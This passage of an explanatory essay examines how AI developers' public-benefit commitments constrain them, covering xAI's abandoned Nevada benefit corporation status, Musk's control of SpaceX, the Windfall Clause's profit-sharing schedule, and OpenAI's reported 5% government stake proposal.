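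On the same day, Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific research, including research on machine learning. He said that being outside a public company would leave room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor but does not have to hold a controlling stake, so Dean's position is quite different from that of DeepMind's founders, who had already sold the whole company.

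### xAI's short time as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, as Peterson first reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. A benefit corporation is Nevada's version of Delaware's public benefit corporation. xAI's stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

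The wording of the quoted purpose comes from the statute. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* gives every benefit corporation the purpose of creating "general public benefit", which it defines in nearly the same words. The company could have added a specific benefit, such as the safe development of AGI, and declared that it took priority over everything else, but the quoted purpose does neither.

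In August 2025, CNBC reported, citing Nevada corporate records, that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by 9 May 2024. Ten weeks before that date, Musk had filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. xAI's change went unreported for more than fifteen months, and the company does not appear to have explained it publicly.

Musk could answer that the cases differ because OpenAI was a charity that took tax-deductible donations, while xAI was always a business whose investors expected a return. That is a good legal distinction, but it does less to support his wider complaint that OpenAI put profit ahead of humanity, since he let his own company drop a much weaker obligation.

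### The vote to leave, and what lapses with it

In Nevada, a benefit corporation gives up its status by amending its articles. The amendment needs at least two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of shares, including those that normally have no vote. The two-thirds is measured against all outstanding shares, so a shareholder who doesn't vote counts against the change. If a company has one class of 90 million founders' shares and another of 30 million investors' shares, investors with just over 10 million shares can block the change, even if every founder is in favour. On paper this is a much better safeguard than the simple majority that Delaware now requires.

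The shareholder vote required to leave benefit corporation status protects the public only if some shareholders want it to. Nobody outside the company votes, and leaving frees the directors from a duty that might cost investors money. Nevada law lets a shareholder who objects when a company becomes a benefit corporation make it buy back her shares at market value, but the section on leaving gives no such right to a shareholder who invested because of the public purpose.

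| | Benefit corporation in Nevada | After it gives up the status |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on workers, customers, society and the environment | Directors must consider them | Directors may consider them |
| Reporting | A yearly benefit report, also posted on the company's website | No benefit report |
| Who may sue over the public benefit | The company; a director; a holder of 2% of a class of shares; a holder of 5% of a parent company; anyone named in the articles or bylaws | Nobody |

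The duty to consider is at least as easy to meet as Delaware's duty to balance, unless the company has declared a priority. Directors who discuss the risk to the public for ten minutes before releasing a model have met the duty to consider it. Neither the directors nor the company owes damages for failing to create a public benefit.

The report could have been more useful, because in it the board has to state whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose. The report also has to assess the company against an outside organisation's standard. The statute lets the company do this assessment itself and does not require an audit, contrary to The Decoder's claim that an outsider must do it. xAI had given up the status by 9 May 2024 at the latest. If its financial year followed the calendar, its first report was normally due by 29 April 2024, so it had to report at most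 once.

Nevada lets a company name anyone in its articles or bylaws as a person who may sue. A developer could therefore give a safety institute or a university the standing that Delaware's statute reserves for stockholders. But the right to sue ends if the company gives up its benefit corporation status, and the outsider has no vote on that decision. To make the right last, the company would also have to give the outsider a class of shares, because every class must approve ending the status.

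### Who controls xAI now

Musk merged xAI with his social media company, X, in March 2025, and combined the merged company with his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May for its stock market listing, states that each Class B share carries ten votes and that Class B holders can elect a majority of the board. Musk has about 94% of those shares and roughly 85% of all the votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. He is also chief executive and chairs the nine-member board (Reuters, *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*).

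Stockholders who disagree with him have little recourse. To sue, they must together hold at least 3% of the stock, under a provision that Texas law allows. That is $45 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, compared with $2 million at a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware. SpaceX also sends disputes to arbitration and bars investors from bringing class actions.

If xAI had remained a benefit corporation, the merger would have made that status much less secure. As sole owner, SpaceX would have held every vote in every class of shares, so it could have ended the status whenever Musk wished. Investors with 5% of SpaceX could have sued while it lasted, but Musk is one of the very few people who own that much.

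Musk told Tesla's investors in 2025 that he wanted more control over the company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, a vote to remove him could succeed only if he supported it.

### How much the commitments had constrained either company

DeepMind's agreement applied to AGI, which DeepMind had not built when the talks with Google ended, so the agreement's main term was never triggered. There is no public record of the Ethics Board stopping a project. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much with DeepMind's research. The agreement may have made Google more cautious, but DeepMind's fame and the risk of losing its staff explain that restraint at least as well.

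The duty at xAI applied from the day it was founded, including when the company released its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. The duty would have been easy to satisfy, and no one is known to have sued to enforce it. When it ended, the main practical loss was the yearly report, in which xAI's directors had to say whether the company had failed the public. Outsiders could have checked a few years of these reports against the company's conduct, and a false one could have supported a claim for deception.

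## Promises to share the gains: the Windfall Clause and public shareholdings

xAI's duty to have a positive impact on society was too vague for anyone to say whether the company had met it. A promise to pay money is easier to check, because a court can compare the payment with the company's accounts. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the original idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report.

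The Windfall Clause is meant for a future in which a few companies earn a large part of the world's income while AI puts many people out of work. Developers would have to sign early, because a company gives up much less by promising to share a fortune when it doesn't yet know whether it will earn one.

### How much a developer would pay

The payment depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration.

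| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year, a round number somewhat below today's figure, and a developer's profit is 2% of that, or $2 trillion. The developer gives away nothing from the first $100 billion, $9 billion from the next $900 billion and $200 billion from the remaining $1 trillion. In total it gives away $209 billion, or about 10.5% of its profit.

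In 2018, Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output, and only Saudi Aramco's was above 0.1%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profit had reached 1%. They included the 1% payment rate so that a company would make small payments well before it owed large ones. The early payments would test the arrangement and make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

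The money would go to one or more "distributors", the other parties to the contract. A distributor could be a fund run by experts in fields such as public health, or a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Dividing $209 billion equally among 8.2 billion people would give each about $25. If only the poorest tenth received it, each would get about $255.

### Whether directors may sign

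Delaware corporations may give to charity, but the directors of an ordinary corporation need to believe that a gift serves the company. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to that belief. Delaware courts also ask whether a gift is reasonable, and use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The court allowed the gift without deciding the percentage.

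A developer earning 2% of world output would already exceed that guide, and one earning 10% would give away 18% of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors signed. They compare the clause to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but Facebook's success did not by itself make the grant excessive.

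"The Windfall Clause" estimates the expected cost of signing for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If the company reached those earnings, it would owe $488 billion a year. The paper reduces each payment by 10% for every year of delay, which gives an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars. The more usual method, which divides by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. Either sum is small enough that a large company could justify paying it for easier recruitment and less political hostility.

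That estimate no longer fits the leading developers. Suppose a board in 2026 thinks there is a 20% chance that its company will owe $209 billion every year from 2036. At a 10% discount rate, the expected cost is about $177 billion, or a seventh of OpenAI's November valuation. Directors would struggle to defend that as a way to win goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this difficulty and called the project time-sensitive.

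Unlike Alphabet's directors, the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic could sign an expensive clause for the public's sake without claiming that it would pay for itself, because both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs).

A stockholder would have to challenge the clause quickly. Delaware courts usually allow three years for such a claim, and they do not treat each payment under an existing contract as a new wrong. If a company signed in 2027 and first owed a large payment in 2035, a challenge then would probably come too late. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent party, here the distributor.

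### Who could enforce it

The distributor could sue for the money, which makes the clause much stronger than OpenAI's Charter. American courts readily enforce pledges to charities, and in some states they do so even if the charity promised nothing in return. California and New York require somebody to have acted on the pledge, but setting up an organisation to receive the money should be enough.

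A distributor might fail to collect what a developer owes. If the distributor were a charity, an attorney general could step in, but might not. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's suggestion that the charity's charter should give an outside party the right to monitor its managers and sue them. That party could be an organisation that has the money and expertise to take on an AI company, since most members of the public do not.

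### How a company might avoid paying

Companies often move profits to countries where they owe less tax. *The global allocation of extractive windfalls* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2025) found that multinational oil and mining companies book a significant share of their windfall profits in low-tax countries where they extract nothing. Moving profits this way would not reduce what a developer owes under a well-drafted Windfall Clause, which would count the profits of the parent company and all its subsidiaries, wherever they book them.

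A controlling owner could avoid the Windfall Clause by building the AGI in a separate company of his own. A contract does not bind a company that never signed it, so the owner would have to sign as well. Selling the technology to an outsider would help him less, because the sale price would count as profit and the clause would apply to it.

If the developer moved abroad, the contract would still bind it, but the distributor might have to enforce it in a foreign court. *England & Wales & Windfalls* was part of a series on whether the clause would be enforceable in seven common-law jurisdictions. Its author shelved the project in 2023.

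Reinvesting revenue may be the easiest way for a developer to avoid paying under the Windfall Clause. A developer with $2 trillion of revenue could put nearly all of it into research and training larger models, and report little profit. Its stockholders would still gain if its share price rose. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the payment schedule so that a company always keeps more by earning more, but it could still postpone profits for years. They suggest basing the payment on the company's market value. The company might then owe more cash than it had, but it could pay in shares instead.

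The parties could also renegotiate, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their AGI clause. An independent charity would have good reason to refuse, since it would give up a claim that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A foundation whose directors also sit on the company's board would be easier to persuade. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest encouraging companies to sign by giving them some influence over how distributors spend the money. That influence could make the distributors less willing to sue the companies.

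The company might also be powerful enough to defy a court by the time the clause applied. To make litigation less unequal, the contract could require the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and share with the distributor any AI that would help the company in court.

### Objections, and the lack of signatories

Investors might prefer developers that have not signed the clause, which would leave the more public-spirited companies short of money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay distributors in shares and sell new investors another class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. They accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it would still distort investment.

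*Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a "middle-ground approach", but leaves open how to compensate the people whose work supplied the training data for generative AI. The illustrative schedule would not help them much, because on the figures above, a developer could earn $100 billion a year from their work and owe nothing.

No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, and the EA Forum still described it as "proposed" in May 2025. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's former profit cap, which O'Keefe and colleagues discuss as a variant.

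### The clause compared with a block of shares

A charity can also share in a developer's success by owning part of the company, as the OpenAI Foundation does. The table compares the Windfall Clause with the 26% stake the Foundation held at the restructuring and the 5% stake OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government. It assumes that world output is $100 trillion and the company pays out all its profit, and it ignores tax.

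| Company's yearly profit | Windfall Clause | 26% stake | 5% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | $130 billion | $25 billion |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | $520 billion | $100 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1.81 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $500 billion |
| $20 trillion | $6.81 trillion | $5.2 trillion | $1 trillion |

The clause pays more than the 5% stake once profit passes about 1.3% of world output, but more than the 26% stake only once profit passes about 13%. Shares are also valuable before the company makes any profit, because the owner can sell them. Unlike a stake, however, the clause is not diluted when the company issues more shares.

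The clause and the Foundation's shareholding could work together. If OpenAI signed the clause and earned $2 trillion, the Foundation would receive about $54 billion less, because the company would pay the $209 billion due under the clause before paying dividends. The Foundation and the distributors together would still have about $155 billion more than the Foundation would have had without the clause.

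### The proposed federal stake

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. Altman called the policy paper containing the idea a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

The 5% figure comes from a Financial Times report of 2 July, which The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The report cites two unnamed people familiar with Altman's early talks with the Trump administration. OpenAI declined to comment and does not appear to have published an offer it could be held to.

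Under the reported plan, each leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and says the companies would donate the shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, name Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as the contributors and value the six stakes at about $800 billion.

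It is unclear whether the other companies would agree. In July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic has instead explored "digital dividends", payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector, as The News International's *OpenAI seeks to hand Trump administration a 5% stake under new proposal* explains.

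The reports do not say whether the government's shares would carry votes. When the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no seat on the board. Even with votes, a 5% stake would not give the government control of an AI developer. The Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors, and the trust and the founders would still elect all seven of Anthropic's.

However, the stake would give the government one useful right at OpenAI. It would exceed the 2% needed to sue over how the company balances profit and the public benefit, which no attorney general can do today.

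OpenAI's existing stockholders would pay for the gift through the dilution of their stakes. Assuming no other dilution, issuing new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged total would reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to 24.7%, a loss of about $16 billion at November's valuation. California's attorney general could ask what the Foundation, as a charity, had received in return. If the new shares came with the right to vote for directors, OpenAI would probably also need the Foundation's written approval to issue them.

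No deal for a government stake in OpenAI had followed by late November 2026. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025. When TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 1 October 2026). Nearly two months later, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the 5% stake only as something Altman had discussed.

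The Financial Times' sources thought the plan might need an act of Congress, but the administration has sometimes acted without one. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that it has announced 43 deals for shares or warrants in private companies, and that analysts say many of them rest on untested legal authority.

### Americans and humanity

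Hill and Menke consider the plan much too small. If the government sold a tenth of the $800 billion in shares each year and the rest grew by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have nothing left. That is about $410 a year for each American. They would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which pays out of its returns. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own about half of each company.

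Even Sanders's fund would belong to one country. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's aim as "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone", but Americans make up only about 4% of humanity. If the fund paid everyone on Earth, each person would get about $17 instead of $410.

OpenAI's mission probably would not lead a court to forbid a payment to Americans. A charity for all humanity can start with some of its beneficiaries, and the PBC's directors could defend the gift as a way to improve relations with the government. But a national fund could not fulfil the mission by itself. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that national taxes mostly benefit the taxing country, and that the most successful AI companies will probably be in countries that are already rich.

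The best argument for a national fund is that the United States can collect the shares and pay its citizens, and no world body has comparable powers. Other governments could tax what AI companies earn from their own citizens. That would work for Germany or Japan, but much less well for a poor country with few paying customers. Such a country might also lose its export industries if machines become cheaper than its workers. The US government could share some of the fund with such countries, but Congress would have to explain to American voters why part of their dividend was going abroad.

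### Receiving money without gaining control

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause would leave control of advanced AI in private hands. They recommend that any shares given to distributors carry no voting rights, partly to avoid legal problems. A developer could therefore pay everything it owed under the clause and still release an AGI that most of the recipients thought too dangerous.

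Another option is a "Sovereign Automation Fund", which would buy shares in AI companies and could give everyone in the world votes that they could not sell. The fund would be very expensive, and boards could resist it with a "poison pill", which typically dilutes any buyer who acquires more than 10% or 15% of a company. Alphabet's share structure would prevent the fund from winning control there.

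Sharing profits can also weaken public control. The Financial Times described the 5% offer as an attempt to clear political obstacles, when government scrutiny had recently delayed new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At November's valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion. If those shares went into a fund that paid voters a dividend, an official who halted a release could reduce the fund's value. The federal government already gains more from the company's success, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, but voters would notice a smaller dividend much sooner than a fall in tax revenue.

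A contract could give the recipients some legal power as well as money. When signing a Windfall Clause, a PBC could give the distributor enough shares to sue over the public benefit, long before any windfall was due. This would cost Anthropic very little because its shares are listed, but it would be expensive for OpenAI while it remains private.
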